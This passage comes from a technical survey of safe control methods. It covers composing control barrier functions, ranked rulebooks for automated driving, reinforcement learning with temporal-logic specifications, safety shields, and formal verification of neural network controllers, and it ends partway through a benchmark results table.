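The two walls fail because "above A" sets a lower limit of 0.5 on the crossing position, while "below B" sets an upper limit of −0.5. Cohen and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated planar quadrotor. Their proof does not limit the inputs, so it may rely on more thrust than a real quadrotor can produce.

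Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, include limits on the control input. Their opening example is a robot that drives into a corner between two walls. The walls might slope at 45 degrees on either side of the robot's path, with the robot a quarter of a metre from the tip, moving at 1 metre per second and able to accelerate at most 1 metre per second squared along each axis. The robot can clear one wall, just grazing it, by braking and veering away. To miss both, it has to stop before the tip, but stopping takes half a metre.

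Their remedy is to design each barrier as if the machine had less control than it has. Suppose each barrier in the corner is designed for only half the available acceleration along each axis. Both barriers then require braking half a metre from the tip. The sideways parts of the accelerations they require cancel, and the forward parts add up to full braking, which is just enough. Breeden and Panagou prove that this works in general if no two barriers push in opposing directions and the reduced set of inputs has a suitable shape. The method does not apply to the two walls, where the pushes are exactly opposite. For such cases, they give an algorithm that repeatedly removes states where the boundaries of several barriers meet and no input satisfies them all. The remaining set is usually smaller than the true safe set. They demonstrate the method in a simulation of a craft that controls its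 orientation.

Other methods check a given list of barriers by computation:

- Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, looks for an algebraic identity that could not hold if the pushes conflicted anywhere that two boundaries meet. This covers infinitely many states at once, but it requires polynomial dynamics and again ignores input limits. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables.
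- Tan and Dimarogonas, whose work *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) summarises, compute the best joint margin at points on a grid and refine the grid where necessary. A full grid is as costly here as it is for value functions.
- Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, check only the corner points of a region and extend the result to every state between them. For this, the terms of the inequalities have to be linear or curve the right way.
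- *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) treats linear systems in which several barriers push along the same direction. Each inequality is then an upper or lower bound on one number, so the bounds are easy to compare, and the paper certifies a region in which the filter always has a solution.

The controller in the 2026 paper on joint-feasibility margins is also designed to avoid conflicts during operation. Before each step, it simulates a few accelerations over one sampling period and gives priority to those that leave the inequalities compatible. This would not help with the two walls, because the joint margin there depends only on τ, which steering cannot change.

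### Barrier functions with deadlines

An ordinary barrier function expresses "always". Designers let the function change with time to express "eventually" with a deadline. *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers* (Lee, Kim and Ames, 2023) mentions this as an established way to carry out temporal logic tasks with one or several robots.

Suppose a robot 9 metres from its charger has to come within 1 metre of it in the next 10 seconds. The designer draws a circle around the charger that shrinks from a radius of 9 metres to 1 metre over that time, and uses

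h(x, t) = radius at time t − distance to the charger.

If h stays non-negative, the robot meets the deadline. The circle shrinks by 0.8 metres per second, so h is a valid barrier for a robot that can drive at 1 metre per second. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the circle would shrink faster than the robot can drive, so h would not be valid. To combine several tasks, the designer takes the smooth minimum of their functions and drops each function when its task is complete.

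This turns a temporal formula into a schedule, and a poor schedule can make compatible tasks conflict. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second starts midway between a charger 4 metres to its right and a depot 4 metres to its left. It has to come within 1 metre of each during the next 10 seconds, which it can do by reaching that distance from the charger after 3 seconds and from the depot after 9. But if it must stay inside a circle around each target, and both circles shrink steadily from a radius of 4 metres to 1 over the 10 seconds, the circles separate at once and the robot cannot be inside both. In a schedule that works, the charger's circle shrinks to 1 metre in the first 3 seconds, while the depot's circle keeps a radius of 7 metres. The depot's circle then shrinks to 1 metre by the deadline. To find this schedule, the designer has to choose the order of the two visits,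 which the formula leaves open.

### At least r of p requirements

Some specifications do not need every requirement to hold. For example, a site may be secure as long as any two of three drones are watching it. Manda and colleagues write "at least two of three" as the maximum of three minimums, one for each pair. This becomes unwieldy for longer lists, since "at least five of ten" is true for 638 different combinations.

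Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, need only one inequality per requirement. At each moment their filter sorts the values h₁, …, hₚ and takes the r-th largest, written h here, as the *pivot*. It then enforces

ḣₖ ≥ −α(h + |hₖ − h|) for every k.

For requirements at or above the pivot, the right-hand side is the usual −αhₖ. The values of those below the pivot may fall faster. If three drones have values 3, 1 and −2 and two have to stay on watch, the pivot is 1, and the values may fall at rates of up to 3α, α and 4α. The third drone can then move further away while the other two keep the site covered. The filter protects exactly the specified set, without the margin lost to smoothing.

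The inequalities can still conflict. *SafeSpace* (2026), which generalises the method, proves safety assuming that a single input satisfies all of them. Conflicts matter more for a single vehicle than for a team of drones, since each drone has its own motors. For the two walls, "above both or below both" is a one-of-two requirement, and at y = 0 the two values tie. The filter then enforces both inequalities in full and fails at the same point as the smooth maximum. An input that varies continuously with the state cannot jump from full speed up to full speed down as y changes sign.

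*Steering with Contingencies* (Lishkova, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to targets. A spacecraft descending to one landing site may need to keep at least r of p alternatives within reach in case it detects a hazard. The filter uses p + 1 constraints, one for each site and one for progress towards the chosen site. Hamilton-Jacobi value functions can describe which sites are within reach, but they have to be computed on a grid beforehand.

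A guarantee of this kind does not specify which requirements will hold, so which two drones are on watch may change from moment to moment. This suits requirements that can stand in for each other, such as landing sites, but not requirements that differ in importance, such as protecting a person and protecting paintwork.

### Slack variables

When requirements conflict and none of them can stand in for another, the designer can let some of them give way. The usual tool is a *slack variable* δ ≥ 0 that loosens an inequality at a price:

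ḣ_B ≥ −αh_B − δ, with a penalty pδ² added to the cost.

The program can then always satisfy the loosened inequality, however large p is. But the vehicle's path depends on which inequalities are loosened. If the proposed input at y = 0 is to drive straight on and both walls have slack with the same penalty, the optimal input is u = 0, and the vehicle drives into the stretch that both walls cover. If only wall B has slack, the vehicle steers up, passes A and hits B.

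Lee and colleagues rank the barriers by importance. The most important one stays strict, and the others get slack according to their rank. The program then has a solution whenever the strict barrier can hold on its own. They tested the method in simulation and on a four-legged robot that walked to a goal through regions with different levels of danger. The robot's behaviour depended strongly on the penalty weights, so they added a sampling procedure to choose them.

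*Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids such tuning by solving a series of nested problems, each of which optimises a less important objective without worsening the results for more important ones. In *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025), a simulated robot arm had to keep its last six links away from three moving obstacles, which required 18 barriers. With ranked slack, the arm kept clear of the high-priority obstacles even when it could not satisfy every constraint.

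### Ranked rules for automated driving

A controller with slack variables chooses how to relax its constraints one control step at a time. Planners can instead compare whole trajectories and choose the one that breaks the rules least. Researchers including Jana Tumova and Emilio Frazzoli developed this approach, called *minimum-violation planning*, in 2013 for robots with conflicting temporal logic specifications. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues extended it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

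In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that gives every trajectory a violation score of zero or more. A speed limit, for example, might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to them. The rulebook also ranks the rules, though two rules may share a rank or have no set order. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Rulebooks don't treat any specification as infeasible, because the car has to choose a trajectory even if every option is terrible.

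When a car passes a parked vehicle, the rule to stay in its lane may conflict with the rule to keep a sideways distance. In experiments by Censi and colleagues, the planner crossed the lane boundary when the distance rule ranked higher, and passed close to the vehicle within the lane when the lane rule ranked higher. If a rulebook leaves the order of two rules open, a developer can rank them later without reversing any preference it already expresses. Adding a new rule at the bottom also preserves existing preferences, but inserting one higher up can reverse them.

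Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

A strict ranking has a drawback when scores vary continuously, because the smallest improvement on a high-ranked rule outweighs any loss on lower-ranked rules. Suppose one way of merging onto a motorway involves tailgating and has a collision risk of 0.9 in a million, while another keeps a proper distance and has a risk of 1 in a million. A controller that strictly ranks collision risk first would tailgate.

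*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold below which all risks count as equally acceptable. If the threshold for collisions is 2 in a million, both manoeuvres meet it, and the distance rule determines the choice between them. Each rule can also have its own measure of risk, such as the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The algorithm divides the possible policies into boxes and discards any box that cannot contain the best policy. Whenever it stops, it returns a policy with a proven bound on how far it is from the best. This requires knowing in advance how fast each risk can change from one policy to the next.

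Enforcing a strict ranking in real time takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to solve one problem per level in every cycle. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, instead solve a single problem ten times a second. It allows slack in constraints, including collision avoidance, at four levels (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency), with much larger penalties at the higher levels. They note that this only approximates a ranking, since a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small loss of safety.

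Hajieghrary and colleagues also used quadratic penalties, which made the solver more reliable but penalise small violations very little. If breaking a rule by an amount s lowers the rest of the objective by gs and adds a penalty of ρs², the best choice is s = g/2ρ, which is never exactly zero. A linear penalty ρs would give s = 0 for any ρ above g.

In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenarios, the controller's average compliance across 16 rules on safety and traffic law was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But its compliance was 2.9 points lower on keeping off non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 points lower on speed limits, with most of these losses in the hardest scenarios.

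### Whether to rank safety requirements

The strongest reason to rank requirements is that when they cannot all be met, some will be violated even if nobody has chosen which. With equal penalties, the vehicle hit both walls when it could have missed one. A ranking also lets engineers check the decision afterwards. The controller of Hajieghrary and colleagues, for example, records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle.

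However, a ranking can contain moral and legal choices that an engineer may not be entitled to make. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards it. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a crash. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and accepted the faster crash. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set such priorities after a public debate. They think the only undisputed priority is that human safety comes first.

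The right order of rules can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above traffic rules and drive against traffic. The benchmark starts from a default ranking of groups of rules and swaps their order to better match people's judgements of sample trajectories. This method needs examples of the rare conflicts in which the ranking matters most.

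Slack can also hide a conflict that the designer could have prevented. With wall A strict, wall B relaxed and α = 1, the filter for the two-wall vehicle never reports an error. At y = 0 it starts violating wall B's constraint at x = −0.5, although the vehicle could have avoided both walls by turning before x = −1. A ranking is right for the car in the experiment, which had no warning. For walls known from the start, the designer should compute the joint safe set first and keep the ranking for emergencies.

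## Learned policies that must satisfy several specifications, 2017 to 2026

Reinforcement learning can often do without the model of the dynamics that most barrier functions and grid calculations need. A policy, usually a neural network, acts in the system or a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward. A designer with several requirements has to express all of them through the reward or attach something to the policy that enforces them. Researchers usually report how often the trained policy satisfied its requirements in test runs, and only a few methods come with a proof that it always will.

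### Why a sum of rewards is not a conjunction

The simplest approach is to give each requirement its own reward and add the rewards up. Suppose a robot must deliver parcels and never enter the stairwell. It earns 1 point per parcel and loses 3 points each time it enters the stairwell. If it cuts through the stairwell once per shift, it delivers 10 parcels and scores 10 − 3 = 7. If it stays out, it delivers 6 parcels and scores 6. The policy with the highest reward therefore breaks the stairwell rule.

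A penalty above 4 would correct this, but on a day with twice as many parcels it would have to be above 8. If the penalty P is too large, the robot does best by never leaving its charger. For example, if the robot has a 5% chance of slipping into the stairwell even on the longer route, that route has an expected score of 6 − 0.05P, which is negative for P above 120.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, saw both effects with a simulated vehicle. It had to stay in its lane while following, as closely as possible, a winding path that crossed the lane's edge. With a low penalty for violations, only 1.8% of 10,000 test runs stayed within the limits. With a high penalty, all of them did, but the vehicle's typical sideways distance from the path was 1.11 metres, about twice what was achievable without violations.

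Other algorithms adjust the penalty during training until the average level of violation falls below a limit. Individual runs can still exceed that limit, and one such algorithm kept the same vehicle within its limits in only 30% of runs.

### Automata as memory and reward

The standard remedy is to derive the reward from a formula. For example, the formula might require a robot to visit the charger and the depot, in either order, and never enter the stairwell.

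1. A program translates the formula into an automaton. This one has five states: neither place visited, only the charger, only the depot, both, and "broken".
2. The program pairs the automaton's state with the robot's. "In the corridor, charger visited" and "in the corridor, nothing visited" are now different states, so the policy needs no other memory.
3. After each step, a labelling function reports where the robot is, and the automaton moves accordingly.
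4. The robot receives a reward of 1 at every step on which the automaton is in the state "both", and 0 otherwise.

A robot that enters the stairwell receives no reward from then on, however many places it visits. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) notes that the program never has to build the full paired system because it only needs to update the automaton's current state.

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a widely used version, the *reward machine*, in 2018. Its transitions carry rewards, so a designer can also reward partial progress, such as the first of the two visits. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines are as expressive as regular expressions, which can describe only finite-horizon tasks. For tasks that never end, such as visiting both places repeatedly forever, researchers use *Büchi automata*,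 which accept a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

Even with the right automaton, the policy with the highest reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, which favours faster routes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a 5-step route that reaches the goal with probability 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.47, while a 15-step route that always reaches it is worth 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21. Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off because they want efficient policies. The alternative is to discount only at visits to accepting states, not at the steps between them. The loss in satisfaction probability is then at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of accepting visits on runs that eventually fail. If that number stays bounded, this loss approaches zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

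### What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

These methods describe which policy is best, but the algorithm still has to find it by trial and error. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) counted a formula as learnable if an algorithm can return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when one can always tell after some fixed number of steps whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Stay up for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay up" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

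The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g, while action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p. In the second environment the actions are swapped. Always choosing the right action reaches h with certainty, and always choosing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has left g at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

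N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 this gives about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. The specification "never reach q" has the same problem. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

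The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but knowing more about the environment can make a guarantee possible. For example, a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities is enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) also obtains a guarantee by giving the algorithm one additional parameter.

A designer can also change the objective. A fixed time limit makes every formula learnable but removes some distinctions. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on a finite run, "p again and again" and "from some point on, always p" both mean that p holds at the end.

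One logic discounts the temporal operators. With a factor λ below 1, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. AND takes the minimum of the scores it combines. Events in the far future hardly affect the result, so near-optimal policies can be learned without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. If all operators share one factor, the formula can also be translated into a reward machine, and a policy with finite memory is optimal. If the factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory.

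Discounting also makes contradictory specifications hard to detect. No trajectory satisfies "always p and eventually not p", but with λ = 0.99, a policy that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false scores about 0.5. A policy that satisfies "eventually p" after 69 steps gets about the same score, so a designer cannot tell from the score alone whether a specification is impossible to satisfy or was satisfied late.

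*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition that covers both remedies. An objective is learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for any tolerance, some number of steps determines the score to within that tolerance. Guarantees for conjunctions over an infinite horizon are still rare. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves one for a goal that must be met again and again under a single constraint, and leaves multiple constraints to future work.

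### Composing learned tasks without retraining

A robot that has learned two tasks separately would ideally be able to perform their conjunction at once. The inequality for value functions suggests that this should fail, because the minimum of two separate values can overstate the joint value. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found a class of tasks for which a minimum is exact. They assume that:

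- all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics;
- the dynamics are deterministic;
- every run ends in one of a fixed set of goal states, and the tasks differ only in the rewards they give there;
- there are only two possible rewards at a goal, a high one if the task accepts it and a low one if it does not;
- later rewards are not discounted.

The minimum rule itself works without the assumption of two rewards, but the full algebra with AND, OR and NOT needs it.

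Suppose a robot in a corridor is 2 steps from room L on its left, 2 steps from room R on its right, and 16 steps from room C. Task 1 accepts L or C, and task 2 accepts R or C. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and ending in a room gives 2 if the task accepts that room and −0.1 if not. The nearest accepted room for each task is 2 steps away, so both ordinary values are 1.8. Their minimum is also 1.8, but the conjunction accepts only C, which has a value of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

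Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore learn a separate value for every goal, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else:

| Room | Value under task 1 | Value under task 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| R | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The robot takes the minimum for each room, then picks the room with the highest minimum, which is C. Earlier methods approximated AND by averaging the tasks' rewards. That would make L worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 and send the robot there, although L fails task 2.

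This agrees with the general inequality, which is strict only when the two requirements need different actions. Once the goal is fixed, the two tasks differ only in the reward at the end, so the same sequence of actions is best for both and the minimum is exact. The minimum of the ordinary value functions is not exact because each is maximised over goals separately before the minimum is taken.

This conjunction concerns only where a run ends, so it cannot express "visit L and also visit R". If room C did not exist, both composed values would be −0.3, and the robot would still walk into L or R and satisfy only one task. A designer therefore has to check whether the best value corresponds to an accepted goal.

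An agent that has learned two base tasks for four rooms can perform all 16 Boolean combinations of them, and one that has learned four base tasks for 16 rooms can perform 65,536. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that two learned value functions are enough for any number of goals, one for a task that accepts every goal and one for a task that rejects every goal. For each goal, any other task has the same values as one of these two. Combining tasks then only requires intersecting their sets of accepted goals and looking up the values.

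The rule can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action ends in A or B with equal probability, and another ends in A with probability 0.6 and in C otherwise. If the combined task accepts either A or B, the first action always succeeds. But the second action has the highest value for any single goal, because it reaches A with probability 0.6. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed environments in which each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets of n goals has a different best action, so no method that chooses among a small number of learned policies can always be optimal.

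In practice the loss can be small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported policies that were optimal or very close to it in their own tests with random dynamics. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied an agent's chance of slipping in a random direction between 0 and 50% in a world of 16 rooms. The composed policies' return was close to the best possible when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became more frequent.

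### Policies that take a formula as input

Most temporal requirements also concern what happens on the way to a goal. DiRL (2021) handles these by splitting a formula into a graph of subtasks, training a policy for each edge and searching for the best path, but a new formula can require new training. Other researchers train a single network that takes the formula as an input, so it can be tried on formulas that were not used in training.

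LTL2Action, which Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, feeds the syntax tree of an LTL formula into a graph neural network. After each step, the method rewrites the formula to show what remains to be done. For example, "eventually red, and after that eventually green" becomes "eventually green" once the agent has reached red. The agent gets its reward when the formula reduces to "true", so the method works only for tasks that end.

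DeepLTL also handles tasks that never end. Its network takes a *reach-avoid sequence*, such as "reach a while avoiding b, then reach c". It is trained on random sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for touching something it should avoid. To carry out a new formula, the program builds the automaton, lists every route through it that satisfies the formula, and uses the learned value function to estimate which route is most promising from the current position. If the task is "reach green or yellow, and never touch blue", it can choose yellow because blue lies in front of green. The value function scores reaching and avoiding along the same trajectory, so it can detect when a target is near but hard to reach safely.

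Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 complicated formulas in three simulated environments: a grid with letters, a robot among coloured zones, and a flat world where zones overlap. Its average success rate ranged from 86% to 100%, compared with 7% to 100% for LTL2Action.

Methods that pursue one subgoal at a time can fail when how they achieve the first affects the second. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) built a simple example in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. The agent must pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the formula. Two rooms contain parcels, but only one has the right tool, and one-way conveyor belts prevent the agent from turning back. A policy given only "get a parcel" has to guess the room and succeeds half the time. Their method, SemLTL, quickly learned to choose the correct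 room.

A narrow focus can work well where no such trap exists. On three test formulas, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) succeeded in 96% to 100% of runs, compared with 81% to 91% for DeepLTL.

DeepLTL's own weakness is the size of the automaton, because it has to enumerate all the routes before it can act. SemLTL builds only the automaton states that the agent actually reaches. Abate and colleagues compared the methods on increasingly large formulas in the letter grid:

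| Type of task | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small formulas from earlier work | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Alternative chains of targets, each with something to avoid | 233 | 57% | no action within 10 minutes | 99% |
| Rules of the form "if this appears, respond" | 300 | 74% | no action within 10 minutes | 100% |
| Alternative chains with one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12% | no action within 10 minutes | 91% |

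SemLTL typically constructed between three and seven states per run. Its success rate on the largest formulas fell to 79% in the environment with coloured zones, where the robot moves continuously.

SemLTL measures progress by *trueness*. It treats each temporal part of a formula as an independent true-or-false variable and computes the share of combinations that make the formula true. "Eventually red, and eventually always yellow" has two parts joined by AND, so its trueness is 1 in 4, rising to 1 in 2 once the robot has reached red. But "eventually red, and never red" also has a trueness of 1 in 4, although nothing can satisfy it, because the measure doesn't account for conflicts between the parts. A designer has to check each new formula for such conflicts separately.

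DeepLTL treats "a and b at the same moment" as a goal unrelated to a or b, so even a simple conjunction can be new to its network. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) instead gives the network the Boolean formula, so that it can use what it has learned about each part.

All these success rates were measured by running the policies. DeepLTL and SemLTL both ran each trained policy 500 times per formula or group of formulas. Even 500 runs without a failure would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6% under the same test conditions. These methods do not prevent the network from taking a forbidden action.

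### Shields

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues adapted the safety games used in synthesis to reinforcement learning, using a shield to block unsafe actions during learning. The designer writes the safety requirement as one automaton and describes the environment with another, which must include every response to the learner's actions that could matter for safety. A program then computes the joint safe set, as in synthesis. The shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all stay in that set. It can give the learner a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it.

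The environment model needs no rewards or probabilities, and it can be much coarser than a simulator. But the guarantee holds only if the model includes every relevant behaviour of the environment.

Like the separate filters for the two walls, separately built shields can require incompatible actions. Suppose water arrives at one litre per step, and a controller sends each litre to tank A or tank B, neither of which has an outlet. The controller can order a shutdown at any time, but two more litres arrive before it takes effect. The shield for A, which only has to prevent A from overflowing, never needs a shutdown because it can always send the water to B. The shield for B can likewise always send the water to tank A. When both tanks are full, the shield for A allows water to go only to B, and the shield for B allows it to go only to A. A shield built for both specifications orders the shutdown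 while the tanks still have room for two litres between them.

If the shield is active from the first training step, the learner never violates the requirement, even while exploring. It also never encounters the consequences of forbidden actions, so its policy may be unsafe without the shield. If the designer adds the shield only after training, the policy may keep choosing actions that the shield blocks, causing the same rapid switching as a filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set.

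### Learning with guaranteed safety

Shields built from automata need a finite model. For continuous systems with known dynamics, Yun and colleagues train a main policy together with a filter based on a backup policy. They start from a small region near an equilibrium where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe, and train the backup policy to reach that region quickly without violating any constraint. At every control step, the filter simulates the backup policy and changes the main policy's action as little as possible while ensuring that the backup policy can still reach the region safely.

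The guarantee does not depend on how well either network has learned. A poor backup policy only shrinks the set of states from which the system may operate. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no randomness, that the system starts in a state from which the backup works, and that the filter runs fast enough.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on the vehicle in its lane, which has three state variables, and on a simulated quadrotor with ten. The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top lay above a ceiling of 3 metres. Each method again had 10,000 test runs:

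| Method for the quadrotor | Runs without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Penalty adjusted to limit average cost | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Barrier function as filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Backup filter, backup designed by hand | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup filter, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty came close to perfect safety, with a worst violation of only 4 millimetres, but it does not guarantee a limit on violations in future runs. For the vehicle, the learned backup also gave 100% safety and reduced the sideways error to 0.53 metres, from 0.97 metres with the hand-designed backup.

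Training the quadrotor policy with the filter improved tracking but was not needed for safety. When Yun and colleagues trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every run was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. When they removed the filter from the policy trained with it, no run was safe.

They also tested the filter with a ceiling and two side walls, so it had to enforce three constraints at once. After they redesigned the small safe region and retrained the policies, all 10,000 runs were safe, and the position error was 0.74 metres. A single backup manoeuvre has to satisfy all three constraints, so its next action always satisfies the filter's constraints, and they cannot conflict as separately designed barriers do. The extra walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

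In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rao, Jayanth and colleagues present a method that does not need a known model. It learns the expected return and the safety value of the same policy and uses the smaller of the two as its objective, so a high return cannot compensate for a low safety value. They prove that a version with finite tables of states and actions converges to the best safe policy under several conditions, including a sufficiently large weight on safety and a starting point close to a safe policy. The proof does not cover the neural version, JointSAC.

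JointSAC was tested under adversarial disturbances on 11 simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running machines, with 1,500 test runs per task. Its highest average violation cost was 0.03, on a one-legged hopper. A learned safety filter had no violations on that hopper, but its return was 1,170, compared with 3,267 for JointSAC. JointSAC had a higher return than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks. On a two-legged walker, an algorithm that limits average cost had a higher return than JointSAC, 3,963 against 2,870, but its average violation cost was 0.25, compared with zero for JointSAC.

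## Proving that a trained network meets its specification, 2017 to 2026

Test runs show how often a policy fails from the starting states tested, but a proof can cover every starting state in a region. Researchers have two main ways to prove that a trained neural network meets its specification. One is to calculate bounds on everything the network and the machine it controls could do over a fixed period. The other is to train a *certificate* alongside the policy. This is a second function whose properties imply that the specification holds.

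Both methods end by checking one fixed controller, which makes conjunctions much easier to prove. A fixed controller produces the same trajectories whichever requirement an engineer is checking, so proving ten requirements separately also proves that the controller meets all ten together. The vehicle in front of the two walls passed both separate tests only because its steering could differ between them.

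### Bounding everything a network can do

A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and then applies a simple function, often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z. For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches these combinations for an input that violates the specification. If no such input exists, Reluplex proves that the network meets the specification. The problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

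Most current tools calculate bounds instead of exact answers. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the network sets the control input to

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

and the state then changes to x + 0.5u. The two neurons together compute u = −x, so the state halves at every step. Starting anywhere between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

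The simplest tool, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through one operation at a time:

1. If x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The difference u then lies between −1 and 1.
3. The next state x + 0.5u then lies between −1.5 and 1.5.

The calculated range has grown, although every trajectory shrinks. The range for u was correct, but the third line combines x = 1 with u = 1, and u is −1 when x is 1. The next step starts from the wider range and repeats the error, so after ten steps the calculated range runs from about −58 to 58.

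Linear bounds preserve the link between x and u. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5 for both neurons, u lies within 0.5 of −x, so the next state lies within 0.25 of 0.5x, and therefore between −0.75 and 0.75. With α = 1, the calculation gives the exact range, −0.5 to 0.5. This lies inside the original range, so checking one step is enough to prove that the state never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

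*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading tool, α,β-CROWN, applies this idea to large networks. The tool works backwards from the output to the input, replaces each curved or kinked function with linear bounds, and can optimise slopes such as α. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the specification holds, it splits the range of inputs and recomputes the bounds on each piece. In the example, splitting at x = 0 makes both neurons linear on each half, so the bounds become exact. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool also searches directly for violations, so it may return a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

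α,β-CROWN checks each part of an AND separately. An OR needs more care, because different parts may hold in different places. "If the car is within 10 metres, the brakes are on" means "the car is further away, or the brakes are on", and neither half has to hold everywhere. The tool therefore has to prove at least one half on every piece of the range.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

A proof about a controller has to cover the network and the machine together over many steps, and each step can widen the bounds. Researchers compare tools for this task every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. The table gives some results for three of them.

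| Problem | State variables | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
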